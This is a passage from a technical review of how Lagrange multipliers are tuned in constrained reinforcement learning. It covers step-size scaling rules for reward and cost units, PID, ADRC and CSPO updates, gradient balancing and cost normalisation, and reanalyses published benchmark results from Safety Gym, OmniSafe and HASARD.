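| 1 | 538, cost 12.5 | 538, cost 10.0 | 545, cost 13.4 |
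| 4 | 530, cost 1.3 | 534, cost 9.6 | 534, cost 7.7 |

Averaged over all eight factors, return was 514 for the constant step size, 529 for InvLin and 531 for InvQua. Much of that gap comes from the factor of 0.2. Without it, the averages are 527, 533 and 534. The adaptive rules also have an advantage at that factor when λ is low, because they take larger steps than the constant rule, which would help any method whose step size is too small. InvLin's steps are larger whenever λ is below 1, and InvQua's whenever λ is below about 1.7.

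The adaptive rules didn't meet the budget more reliably than the constant step. Mean cost was within the budget of 10 at five of the eight factors for the constant step and InvQua, and at four for InvLin. The robustness test therefore supports only the claim that the adaptive rules lose less return when the designer picks too small a step. The results on the Circle tasks are better evidence for adapting the step to λ, because the adaptive rules beat constant steps both below and above the range the rules used.

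### When the policy outruns its critics

Timescale separation requires a fast policy, but the policy can also be too fast. Simsir and colleagues report that their SAC-Lagrangian baseline needs its low policy step size on the Goal tasks. When they raised it from 0.000005 to 0.0003, return on PointGoal1 fell to about zero.

The likely reason is that SAC trains the policy to choose actions with high critic estimates, so a policy that changes too quickly can exploit errors in those estimates before training corrects them. On the Goal tasks, the critics' step size is 200 times the policy's at the low setting, but only about three times at the high one.

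Simsir and colleagues saw a clear case of such exploitation in the same baseline. The policy found actions for which the cost critic predicted a total cost of about −800, although the true value must lie between 0 and 100. Return collapsed in that run too. They fixed this by keeping the critic's predictions from going below zero. Markowitz and colleagues found a related problem on Safety Gym with SAC and TD3, where errors in the predicted values distorted the balance between reward and penalties and could severely limit learning.

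The only evidence for the collapse on PointGoal1 is a remark about one baseline, without a learning curve or a number of seeds, so it can't establish the cause. A policy step size of 0.0003 isn't too high in general, since the same baseline uses it on the velocity and Circle tasks, with critics that learn at the same rate. On those tasks, though, the networks are larger and the algorithm adjusts the amount of exploration during training.

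In the version that Simsir and colleagues kept for the Goal tasks, the multiplier's nominal step size is twice the policy's, which reverses the nominal order in the proofs. For algorithms with critics, it is safer for the critics to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, with speed measured by how far each one's output moves per episode.

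## Reward and cost on different scales

The multiplier λ converts cost into reward, so it is measured in reward per unit of cost. The gradient update multiplies the violation, measured in cost, by the dual step size η to get the change in λ, so η is measured in reward per squared unit of cost. If a designer or a software library changes the units of reward or cost, training with the same initial multiplier λ0 and the same η will produce a different policy on what is otherwise the same task.

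### The scaling rules

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by ρ, and every cost and the budget by σ. The ranking of policies by return stays the same, and so does the set of policies within budget, so the best policy doesn't change. With a multiplier λ′ in the new units, the Lagrangian is

ρJ_R − λ′σ(J_C − d) = ρ[J_R − (λ′σ/ρ)(J_C − d)].

The bracket is the original Lagrangian with λ = λ′σ/ρ. Rescaling therefore changes the optimal multiplier from λ* to λ*ρ/σ.

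The learning path stays the same only if λ′ equals λρ/σ after every update. The gradient update adds η′σg to the new multiplier and ηg to the old one, so η′σ must equal ηρ/σ, which gives η′ = ηρ/σ². With Adam, the scale of the violation cancels out if the violation is much larger than the tiny constant Adam adds to its denominator, so η′ = ηρ/σ. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

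| Rule for the multiplier | λ0 changes by | Step size or gains change by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | ρ/σ | ρ/σ² |
| PID update, all three gains | ρ/σ | ρ/σ² |
| Adam on λ | ρ/σ | ρ/σ |
| Plain gradient step on log λ | ρ/σ | 1/ρ |
| Adam on log λ | ρ/σ | 1 (no change) |

Adam on log λ is the only rule here whose step size can stay the same when reward or cost is rescaled, because rescaling only shifts log λ by a constant. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline from Simsir and colleagues uses this rule on the velocity tasks, but its starting value of 0.001 still depends on the units.

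The rules are exact only if nothing else in the algorithm depends on the units of reward or cost. Multiplying rewards by ρ also multiplies the policy gradient by ρ, so with plain gradient steps the policy step size p must become p/ρ. Adam cancels that factor if it updates the policy. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ makes the factor depend on the multiplier. It becomes ρ(1 + λ)/(1 + λρ/σ), where λ is the old multiplier. If ρ = 10 and σ = 1, the gradient is 10 times as large at λ = 0 but only 1.8 times as large at λ = 1.

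Limits in raw units cause similar trouble. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark of tasks in the video game Doom, lists a PPO setting that lets a predicted return move by at most 1.0 in one update. If rewards are ten times as large, the same limit is ten times as tight relative to the returns.

### Counting events per step instead of per episode

A designer can change the cost units simply by reporting a rate instead of a total. An episode has 1,000 time steps, so a budget of 25 events per episode might be restated as 0.025 events per step, which corresponds to σ = 1/1,000. The next table applies the rules to a task where λ* was 1.

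| Quantity | Events per episode | Events per step |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 25 | 0.025 |
| Violation at 60 events per episode | 35 | 0.035 |
| λ* | 1 | 1,000 |
| η, gradient update | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| η, Adam | 0.035 | 35 |
| λ0 | 0.001 | 1 |

The gradient update needs an η a million times larger. One factor of 1,000 makes up for the smaller violations, and the other is needed because λ must change by 1,000 times as much.

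If the designer leaves η at 0.002, a steady excess of 25 events per episode adds only 0.00005 to λ in each round, so reaching λ* takes 20 million rounds instead of 20. With Adam at η = 0.035, λ grows faster but still reaches only about 17.5 in the 500 updates of OmniSafe's example run, less than 2 percent of λ*. The policy trains almost as if there were no constraint, and a logged violation of 0.025 can make the constraint look nearly satisfied.

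The millionfold change applies only if the policy's training objective also uses costs per step. Many implementations have two cost scales, one for the costs that train the policy (σ_p) and one for the violation in the multiplier update (σ_m). In that case, λ* is multiplied by ρ/σ_p, and η under the gradient update is multiplied by ρ/(σ_p × σ_m). If the designer restates only the violation per step, λ* stays at 1 and η has to grow a thousandfold. Dividing the violation by the budget also changes only σ_m.

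Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 and a K_I of 0.01. That K_I is equivalent to 0.001 on raw costs if the scaling applies only to the violation, and to 0.0001 if it also applies to the policy's costs.

### A test with rescaled rewards

In the same paper, Stooke and colleagues trained on PointGoal1 with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The budget was 25, and the PID gains were K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1 throughout.

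The three settings produced very different learning curves. With rewards ten times as large, training behaved as it would with gains one-tenth the size, as the rules predict. The final multipliers were roughly a factor of ten apart, except that the largest was still increasing when training stopped.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule more directly in further runs that used only the integral term and scaled K_I with the rewards. They set K_I to 0.001 for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 0.01 for unchanged rewards and 0.1 for rewards multiplied by 10. These runs had the same learning dynamics, on both PointGoal1 and the harder DoggoGoal2. The experiment rescaled only rewards, so it did not test the factor of 1/σ² for costs, which comes from the algebra.

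### A sweep of fixed penalties

Tomilin and colleagues tested four cost factors on the easiest level of all six tasks. Their baseline, PPOCost, multiplies the cost by a fixed factor and subtracts it from the reward. It has no learned multiplier, so the sweep measures how strongly results depend on the size of a penalty, not how well an adjustable multiplier works. Each cell gives the published reward and cost.

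| Task | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 16.4, cost 9.1 | 3.9, cost 1.6 | 0.1, cost 0.1 | 0.0, cost 0.0 |
| Volcanic Venture | 128.6, cost 92.2 | 42.3, cost 19.1 | 25.9, cost 6.0 | 17.6, cost 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush | 94.9, cost 50.5 | 57.0, cost 23.1 | 18.3, cost 6.0 | 0.0, cost 0.0 |
| Collateral Damage | 109.6, cost 41.3 | 86.7, cost 33.2 | 64.8, cost 24.6 | 30.4, cost 8.6 |
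| Precipice Plunge | 609.7, cost 408.4 | 441.6, cost 399.1 | 196.9, cost 2.3 | 203.5, cost 1.2 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 35.3, cost 13.3 | 27.9, cost 10.3 | 18.4, cost 6.4 | 0.6, cost 0.2 |

No single factor suits all six tasks. Raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 cuts cost by 99 percent on Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons back to a base without overloading itself, but by only 40 percent on Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at enemies standing near neutral characters. At a factor of 2, the agent earns no reward on two tasks and almost none on a third.

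The published rewards at low factors are probably too high. At a factor of 0.1, they exceed those of unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost, on every task. On Precipice Plunge, the reward is 610, compared with 243 for PPO. Training subtracted only a tenth of the cost from the reward, and the evaluation probably added the full cost back to this penalised return. Removing the extra 90% of the cost gives 610 − 0.9 × 408 = 242. The same correction at a factor of 0.5 also gives 242. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but the correction brings the reward below PPO's on all six tasks and leaves the costs unchanged.

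On Precipice Plunge, cost drops from 399 to 2 as the factor rises from 0.5 to 1, because of the units used for reward and cost. The agent has to get to the bottom of a cave. It receives a reward of 0.05 per unit of depth, and a fall adds a cost of 0.1 for every unit beyond the first 96. PPO's reward of 243 corresponds to a depth of about 4,870 units. Jumping the whole way would give a cost of about 477, very close to PPO's measured cost of 476. At a factor of 0.5, such a jump earns 243 and loses 239, a small net gain. At a factor of 1, it makes a net loss of 234. If the reward were 0.5 per unit of depth, the agent would have stopped jumping at a factor of about 5 instead of 0.5.

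The sweep is a less reliable guide to exact values. In the benchmark's main experiment, PPOCost with a factor of 1 had a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 3.7 on Armament Burden, but in the sweep the same factor gave 0.1 for both. Either results vary a lot between runs or some other setting differed.

On the easiest level, a learned multiplier kept cost close to the budget despite these differences in scale. In the main experiment, PPO-Lagrangian used a multiplier step size of 0.01 on every task, and its cost on that level ended between 45 and 52 on three tasks and between 5.2 and 5.7 on the other three. But those runs lasted 500 million time steps, which gave λ far more time to adjust than most Safety Gym experiments allow. Reward was also often much lower than with PID control. On Precipice Plunge, for instance, it was 147, compared with 232 for PID control.

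### Scale changes inside the algorithm

Several common components rescale reward or cost during training, so their scales can change even if the designer never changes the units.

**Running reward normalisation** divides each reward by a running estimate of reward standard deviation. As the robot starts to reach goals, that estimate may rise, which lowers ρ. If the estimate rises fourfold, λ* falls to a quarter. At η = 0.035, Adam takes about 86 updates to lower λ from 4 to 1, which is 1.7 million time steps at 20,000 steps per update. The policy is too cautious during that time.

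Running cost normalisation can also change the constraint itself. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and 25 events per 1,000 steps, the standard deviation is 0.156. If the multiplier update divided costs by this number but kept the budget at 25, it would enforce a limit of 3.9 events per episode. As events became rarer, the standard deviation would shrink and the limit would tighten further, towards about 0.6. The multiplier update has to use raw costs to avoid this.

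**Discounting** gives different weights to rewards and costs that arrive at different times. For example, the shortcut's reward of 0.9 might come 100 time steps after its 10 steps of contact begin. If the critic uses undiscounted totals, the policy stops taking the shortcut at λ = 0.09. If the critic uses a discount factor of 0.99, the reward falls to 0.33 but the cost only falls to about 9.6, so the policy stops taking the shortcut at a λ of about 0.034.

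No constant factor corrects for this, because the effect depends on the delay. OmniSafe also has separate discount factors for reward and cost. If a change in behaviour adds 0.01 to the cost of every later step, the total discounted increase is 1 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 with a factor of 0.999, while an immediate contact counts as 1 in both cases.

The baseline from Simsir and colleagues mixes two such scales. It updates its multiplier λ by comparing the total cost of whole episodes with a budget, but λ then weights the discounted future cost predicted by the policy's critic, which can't exceed 100.

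**As the policy improves**, the trade-off between reward and cost changes even without normalisation. A clumsy robot might gain only 0.2 reward from the shortcut, so λ = 0.02 is enough to discourage it. Once the robot drives well and gains 0.9 from the shortcut, λ has to be 0.09. Stooke and colleagues point out that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within one run, and that the multiplier then has to adjust.

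Extra terms in the multiplier update can also have mismatched units. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the update sums costs over an episode but averages the image-based danger scores over its time steps. That helps explain why the scores barely moved λ. Summing the scores over a 1,000-step episode would have raised the term's maximum from 0.0049 to 4.9, about a third of the median violation.

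### Standardised advantages and OmniSafe's defaults

PPO implementations often standardise advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If s_R and s_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages, and the algorithm standardises each separately, the policy trains on

A_R/s_R − λA_C/s_C = (1/s_R)[A_R − λ(s_R/s_C)A_C],

leaving out the means. The effective weight on raw cost is λ × s_R/s_C. With s_R = 0.5 and s_C = 2, a logged λ of 1 has the same effect as a λ of 0.25 on raw advantages.

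OmniSafe's documentation describes the same treatment for reward and cost, but when a user turns on standardisation for both, the code divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation. It centres the cost advantages without rescaling them, so the effective weight is λ × s_R.

The multiplier update is separate from all this. In OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian, it uses the logged mean cost per episode. Standardisation therefore changes which scaling rule applies under the gradient update:

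| Advantages in the policy update | Effective weight on raw cost | λ* changes by | η changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | λ | ρ/σ | ρ/σ² |
| Reward standardised, cost centred | λ × s_R | 1/σ | 1/σ² |
| Both standardised | λ × s_R/s_C | 1 | 1/σ |

With OmniSafe's options on, multiplying all rewards by 10 should hardly affect the multiplier, but multiplying all costs by 10 still divides λ* by 10.

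OmniSafe's basic storage class for training data leaves both kinds of standardisation off by default. Its version for parallel environments requires an explicit choice. PPO-Lagrangian has its own options for both, usually loaded from a preset file, so the class default doesn't determine which settings a particular run used. Comparing λ between two runs therefore requires the saved configuration of each.

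### Balancing the gradients

Stooke and colleagues proposed to remove the dependence on units at the point where reward and cost meet, in the policy gradient:

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, with β = |∇J_R|/|∇J_C| and u = λ/(1 + λ).

This is the factor β that Spoor and colleagues later used in their revised sweep to give reward and cost equal weight at λ = 1. Stooke and colleagues smooth β with a moving average that keeps 90 percent of its previous value.

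With balancing and the same gains, the runs at reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 had nearly identical learning curves on PointGoal1. On DoggoGoal2, with the integral term alone, the curves were roughly the same across reward scales. This is strong evidence that the method removes the effect of a constant reward scale. It doesn't establish that one set of gains suits different tasks, which can also differ in the shape of their frontiers.

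Balancing also cancels σ in the policy gradient, through the ratio β, but the multiplier update still uses the violation in raw units. Under the gradient update, restating costs per step would still require an η 1,000 times as large.

The one-parameter model from the discussion of relative speed shows two ways in which balancing can fail. There the reward gradient is a(1 − x) and the cost gradient is 1, so β = a(1 − x) for x up to 1. Leaving out the division by 1 + λ, the policy moves in proportion to

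a(1 − x)(1 − λ).

At x = 1, where return is highest, this is zero for every λ. If a designer first trains a policy on reward alone and then switches on the constraint, the reward gradient may be close to zero, and β then shrinks the cost gradient to nearly zero as well. The multiplier keeps rising, but the policy barely moves. In practice, noise in the estimated reward gradient would keep β above zero, so the policy would likely move slowly rather than stop completely.

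The second failure concerns damping. In the unbalanced model, the reward gradient weakens as x rises, which pulls the policy back and damps oscillations. With balancing, the cost gradient weakens by the same proportion and the pull disappears. Near the budget the model becomes

x″ + paη × x = 0,

which oscillates forever at any step size. A proportional term restores the damping, and Stooke and colleagues had one in their main balancing test. Real gradients are noisy and β lags behind them, so some damping may survive without it. Still, balancing and PID control go together better than balancing and the plain gradient update.

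A cost gradient near zero causes the opposite problem. If the robot barely touches a hazard in one batch, |∇J_C| is tiny and β is very large. Suppose β is normally 1 and one batch gives 100. The moving average jumps to 10.9 and takes 22 more rounds to fall below 2. During those rounds, cost has several times its intended influence because of one batch that contained almost no information about it.

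Noise distorts β even when both gradients are large, because it adds to their measured length. If both true gradients have length 3 and the reward estimate has independent noise with a typical length of 4, the measured reward gradient has a length of about 5. Then β is about 1.7 instead of 1, and the algorithm overweights cost.

Gradient length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a long step in the policy's parameters may hardly change its behaviour. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried comparing how far the policy's action probabilities would move after an update on reward alone and after one on cost alone. This also worked, but the learning curves differed more across reward scales than they did with gradient lengths.

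Spoor and colleagues named the lack of reward-scale invariance as a main limitation of their first sweep over fixed multipliers. They asked whether adding this invariance would make the curves for different tasks more alike.

### Recent work on normalising costs

Stooke and colleagues suggested running normalisation of rewards and costs as another route worth testing. Work from 2025 and 2026 explores related ideas.

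Because larger predicted costs make λ grow faster, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) replaces the cost term with a safety term that always lies between −1 and 0. This does not bound the reward, so unless the safety term's weight grows with the rewards, the term has far less influence when returns are in the thousands than when they are near 1.

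*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examines whether to normalise reward and cost before or after combining them. It extends GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at the same task and standardises their rewards within the group. One option is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and then standardise the total, so that all terms share one denominator, which depends on every multiplier.

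For example, suppose a reward and two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. With both multipliers at 1, the total has a standard deviation of 1.73, so the reward and each cost enter the update with a weight of 0.58. If the first multiplier rises to 5, the standard deviation rises to 5.2, and the weights on the reward and the second cost both fall by two-thirds, to 0.19, even though the second multiplier is still 1.

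The paper instead standardises the reward and each cost before combining them using the multipliers. It reports more stable multipliers with this order. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robot-control models that it trains inside a learned simulator, on the grounds that separate normalisation preserves the relative structure of reward and cost.

Standardising reward and cost before combining them makes the policy update independent of any constant rescaling, but the scale of the cost then depends on how often violations occur. If half of all attempts violate a constraint and each violation has a cost of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only 1 in 100 attempts does, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the same λ penalises each violation five times as heavily. As the policy becomes safer, λ therefore has to fall to keep the penalty per violation constant.

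## Update rules that adapt or normalise the multiplier's step

Changing the units of cost can require a dual step size η a million times larger, and even in fixed units the right η depends on the shape of the frontier. Researchers have therefore proposed update rules meant to need less tuning. Some divide the violation by the budget, or correct the policy directly when it is over budget. Others estimate what disturbs the cost, solve for the multiplier again in each round, or learn η during training. All of these rules add their own constants, and several of those depend on the unknown optimal multiplier λ*.

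### Dividing the violation by the budget

The simplest change is to express the violation as a fraction of the budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)/d).

For one task with one budget, this rule only rescales the step size. At d = 25, η = 0.05 in this rule has the same effect as η = 0.002 in the plain gradient update. The new η is easier to interpret, because the fraction can't fall below −1 and so η is the most that λ can fall in one round.

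Normalisation helps when the units or the budget change. The fraction has no units, so η has the same units as λ. Restating costs per step instead of per episode then requires an η 1,000 times as large, compared with a million times as large without it.

Normalisation also makes different budgets easier to handle. On the frontier F(C) = 10√C, with a policy that adapts fully after every update, the plain rule settles only if η is below 0.04 at a budget of 25 and below 0.625 at a budget of 4. With the normalised rule, the limits are 1 and 2.5. These equal λ* at the two budgets, so on this frontier a designer who knew λ* would also know the right scale for η.

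*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the multiplier's cap, λ_max, to set that scale. Its multiplier works at test time. A trained network with fixed weights plays a series of episodes on a new task, and the algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λ × predicted cost), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After each episode it updates λ:

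λ ← λ + η(episode cost − budget)/B_max, kept between 0 and λ_max.

B_max is the largest budget in the environment's range. Dividing by the current budget instead would fail in the velocity tasks, where the range starts at zero. The study sets η equal to λ_max, so an episode that exceeds its budget by half of B_max raises λ by half of its full range.

| Environment | Budget range | λ_max | Equivalent η on the raw violation |
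|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 to 15 | 1 | 0.07 |
| PointGoal | 10 to 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| CarGoal | 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Ant | 0 to 15 | 30 | 2 |

The last column, λ_max/B_max, still varies by a factor of 30, even though the algorithm divides predicted costs by their standard deviation in the training data. The cap now needs tuning instead. Each cap came from a sweep of eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 on training tasks, and was the largest value up to which return stayed above 75 percent of the return at λ = 0. Such a sweep takes little compute when the network's weights are fixed, but in ordinary training each candidate cap would need its own training runs.

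The study compared step sizes of λ_max, 3λ_max and 10λ_max only in DarkRoom, then used η = λ_max in every environment. This was the smallest value tested, so a smaller step might have worked better. With three seeds, switching the multiplier on lowered the average share of episodes over budget in all five environments, for example from 20.1 to 16.4 percent in CarGoal. In Ant the share fell from 21.0 to 18.4 percent, but the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23. These results support using a multiplier at test time, but they don't show that normalising the violation makes tuning easier, because the study didn't test a version with the raw violation.

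### Estimating the disturbance

Even with a normalised violation, the gradient update is a running sum, and λ still lags behind cost. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested TD3-Lagrangian, address the lag with a technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything the controller can't model as one disturbance, estimates it from measurements and cancels it.

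Let x be the cost, v its rate of change and v′ the rate at which v changes. The model is

v′ = f − λ,

where f stands for everything other than the multiplier that moves the cost, such as the policy's learning and random variation between batches. The paper prints the multiplier with a plus sign, but its update rule follows only if a higher multiplier pushes cost down.

An observer, a small calculation that runs beside training, estimates f from the measured v and the known λ. Its estimate f̂ obeys

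f̂′ = ω_o(f − f̂),

so it closes the gap to the true disturbance at a rate set by the gain ω_o. If f jumps to a new value and ω_o is 0.5, the estimate covers 63 percent of the jump in two rounds.

ADRC also replaces the budget d with a moving target r that starts at the current cost and falls to d at a speed set by a constant c_r. If the cost stays at 60, d is 25 and c_r is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 rounds, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. This avoids a sharp reaction to the large violations of an untrained policy, but allows some of them.

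The multiplier combines the distance from the target, the difference in speed and the estimated disturbance:

λ = k_ap(x − r) + k_ad(v − r′) + f̂ − r″.

Substituting the observer's formula for f̂ gives

λ = (k_ap + ω_o k_ad)(x − r) + (k_ad + ω_o)(v − r′) + ω_o k_ap × (running sum of x − r) − r″.

This is the PID update with a moving target r in place of the budget d. Its gains are K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_D = k_ad + ω_o and K_I = ω_o k_ap. If r equals d from the start, its derivatives are zero and the two rules are identical, apart from the cut-offs at zero. Zhang and colleagues present the disturbance estimate as an addition to PID, but in this final formula it is absorbed into the three gains, so the moving target is the only new part.

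The plain gradient update has K_P = K_D = 0, which requires k_ap = ω_o² and k_ad = −ω_o. The step size is then η = ω_o³, so η = 0.002 gives ω_o ≈ 0.126 and k_ad ≈ −0.126.

Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω_o, above which the observer is stable and its error stays limited, so that designers don't have to search for a value. The bound depends on how strongly f reacts to the cost (L_1) and to the cost's rate of change (L_2), and on how large and fast the remaining fluctuations are. For positive k_ad, two of the bound's conditions amount to K_P > L_1 and K_D > L_2. The gradient update has K_D = 0, so it can't meet the second condition. Nobody knows L_1 and L_2 for a neural network policy, so a designer has to estimate them before calculating the bound.

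The model also assumes that one unit of λ always has the same effect on cost, so changing the reward scale still requires new gains, as it does with PID.

The paper's theoretical analysis finds that ADRC has a smaller estimation error than the gradient update at every disturbance frequency. In experiments on OmniSafe tasks, the paper reports reductions of up to 74 percent in the rate of violations, 89 percent in their size and 67 percent in average cost, with competitive reward. These best-case figures don't show the typical gain, and a lower average cost is an improvement only while the policy is over budget. They also don't measure how much tuning ADRC saves, which would require a sweep over its four settings.

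### Correcting the policy step near the budget

*CSPO* leaves the multiplier's update alone and changes the policy's. When the policy is over budget, the algorithm adds a temporary amount to the multiplier:

effective multiplier = λ + αw × max(0, g), with w = 1/(|∇g|² + ε).

Here ∇g is the gradient of the violation with respect to the policy parameters, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and α lies between 0 and 1.

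The formula is derived from the shortest parameter step that would remove a fraction α of the violation if cost were linear in the parameters. That step has length αg/|∇g|. Suppose a policy with one parameter is 10 over budget and α is 0.3. To remove 3 units of cost, the parameter has to move by 1.5 if cost changes by 2 per unit of the parameter, and by 6 if it changes by 0.5. The correction is therefore smaller where cost is steep and larger where it is flat. A plain gradient step multiplies these moves by the policy step size p, so in practice α sets the strength of the correction rather than the fraction removed. At p = 0.1, one step removes only 3 percent of the violation.

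The added term works like the proportional term in a PID update, except that it acts only when the cost exceeds the budget. The algorithm also recalculates the violation as the policy changes within a round, which removes some of the delay. At α = 0 the method is PPO-Lagrangian.

The correction disappears once the policy is within budget, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem. It also can't keep the policy within budget, so λ still has to reach λ* through its own updates. When the policy is just over budget, the reward gradient can outweigh the correction. *CSPO* proves that a small policy step reduces the violation whenever the violation exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to 1/α. Lowering α from 0.85 to 0.3 nearly triples that threshold.

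Multiplying all costs by ten doesn't change the correction, because the larger violation and gradient cancel the smaller w. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correction ten times weaker relative to reward, unless the code standardises reward advantages.

The main experiments cover nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per task, 10 million time steps and a cost budget of 25. Both methods start the multiplier at λ0 = 0.001 and use η = 0.035. The table gives return with cost in brackets, then the average number of 20,000-step rounds a run needed to get back within budget after a violation.

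| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Recovery, CSPO | Recovery, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 2.3 | 20.7 |

CSPO recovered faster on all nine tasks, but not always with fewer violations. On PointButton, it had 104 violations and PPO-Lagrangian had 83. The differences in return were mostly small, and on HalfCheetah the confidence intervals of about ±400 overlap heavily.

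It is less clear that scaling by the gradient causes CSPO's gain over PPO-Lagrangian. APPO, an earlier method with a quadratic penalty and no such scaling, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, where it needed 3.2 rounds. Much of the gain may come from having any immediate penalty.

*CSPO* also tests four starting values of the multiplier (λ0) and four values of η on navigation and locomotion tasks. CSPO reached similar final returns and costs with starting values between 0.001 and 0.05. At 0.1, returns were lower and the policy kept using less than its cost budget. PPO-Lagrangian's results varied more. High starting values often left it too cautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or swings in cost.

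Changing η mainly affected CSPO's training path and had little effect on the final result, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost swings grew larger at some settings. The paper describes the λ0 results as "improved robustness rather than complete insensitivity".

The λ0 result is hard to explain by the multiplier alone. At η = 0.035, Adam moves the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.001 in about three rounds, and a run has 500. If a start at 0.1 has a lasting effect, either the policy became cautious in the first few rounds or the difference is partly due to chance. The sweep's range is also narrow. Its high λ0 of 0.1 is below the rough figures of 0.37 for CarGoal and 4.3 for HalfCheetah in the SafePO results, so the sweep probably doesn't include a start far above λ*. The evidence on both settings consists of learning curves, which support a difference between the two methods but don't show its size.

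CSPO has its own setting to tune, α, which its main experiments set to 0.3 on navigation tasks and 0.85 on locomotion tasks. An automatic version sets α to the violation divided by the budget, capped at 1, so a cost of 32.5 against a budget of 25 gives 0.3. The automatic version kept to the budget about as well as a fixed α but didn't consistently improve return. The implementation also clips w between two limits and smooths it over rounds, because estimates of the gradient's length are noisy.

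### Solving for the multiplier in each round

Setting λ to its best value for the current policy, instead of moving towards it, would remove the need for η, but this fails if done literally. With the policy fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the best λ jumps from 0 to λ_max as cost crosses the budget.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add curvature so that the answer changes gradually. In each round they find the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises

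τ log(average of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β).

R and C are the return and cost of each episode in the batch, and c is the average cost. The constants τ and β replace the step size. The expression has a single minimum, so the search is simple. It compares the expression's values at two interior points, discards the outer third of the interval that can't contain the minimum, and repeats. After 15 repetitions, an interval from 0 to 10 has shrunk to a width of about 0.02.

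Setting the derivative to zero shows what the search finds:

λ = β(c + m − d), kept between 0 and λ_max.

Here m is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high R − λC. The multiplier is proportional to a cost signal, with β as the gain. It has no running sum, and λ0 affects only the first policy update. Because the signal includes both c and m, the penalty can begin before the policy exceeds the budget. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the penalty begins when that cost reaches half the budget.

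Without a running sum, the cost need not settle at the budget. On the frontier 10√C, with a budget of 25 and equal costs in every episode, the cost can settle only where λ = β(2C − 25) equals the frontier's slope. The next table gives that cost.

| β | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48.4 | 69.6 |
| 0.04 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | 18.3 | 42.8 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 36.3 |

Only β = 0.04 makes the cost equal the budget, and that value is λ*/25. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that the method reaches the constrained optimum if β equals λ* divided by the weighted cost at that optimum. Choosing β exactly therefore requires knowing λ*. β also has the same units as η in the gradient update, so it needs the same rescaling when the units of reward or cost change.

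The other constant, τ, has the units of reward. With the default of τ = 1, an episode whose penalised return is 5 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight. When returns are in the hundreds or thousands, one episode may account for nearly all of m.

Their experiments use β = 0.1, τ = 1 and λ_max = 10 on every task. On five velocity tasks with a budget of 25 and five seeds, the PPO version finished at mean costs between 14.2 and 20.4. On HASARD, the Doom benchmark from Tomilin and colleagues, it met the budget in all 18 combinations of task and level, sometimes by a wide margin. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, cost was 12.8 against a budget of 50. These results are consistent with a gain that is somewhat too high for cost to match the budget exactly, which keeps cost below the budget.

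The low costs didn't always mean low reward. On that level, the method's reward was 19.5, about twice unconstrained PPO's 9.7. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so either the penalty helped PPO learn or the new runs differed in some other way from the archived baseline runs.

With this rule, 6.7 percent of updates during training were over budget on Ant, compared with 38.7 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. On Walker2d the figures were 13.0 and 41.7 percent. The multiplier was no steadier, and on Ant its average change per update was 0.087, more than ten times PPO-Lagrangian's 0.0075. Part of the improvement probably comes from keeping the average cost below the budget, which leaves room for fluctuations. Running PPO-Lagrangian with the budget lowered to 20 would help to separate the effect of this margin from that of the rule.

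Yu and colleagues tested a related alternative, a fixed early penalty with the same starting point and slope when all episodes have the same cost. On Ant, it was over budget in 24.8 percent of updates and finished at a cost of 25.5. Return was nearly the same, at 3,169 against 3,200. Including the current average cost in the signal therefore seems to help beyond the effect of starting the penalty early.

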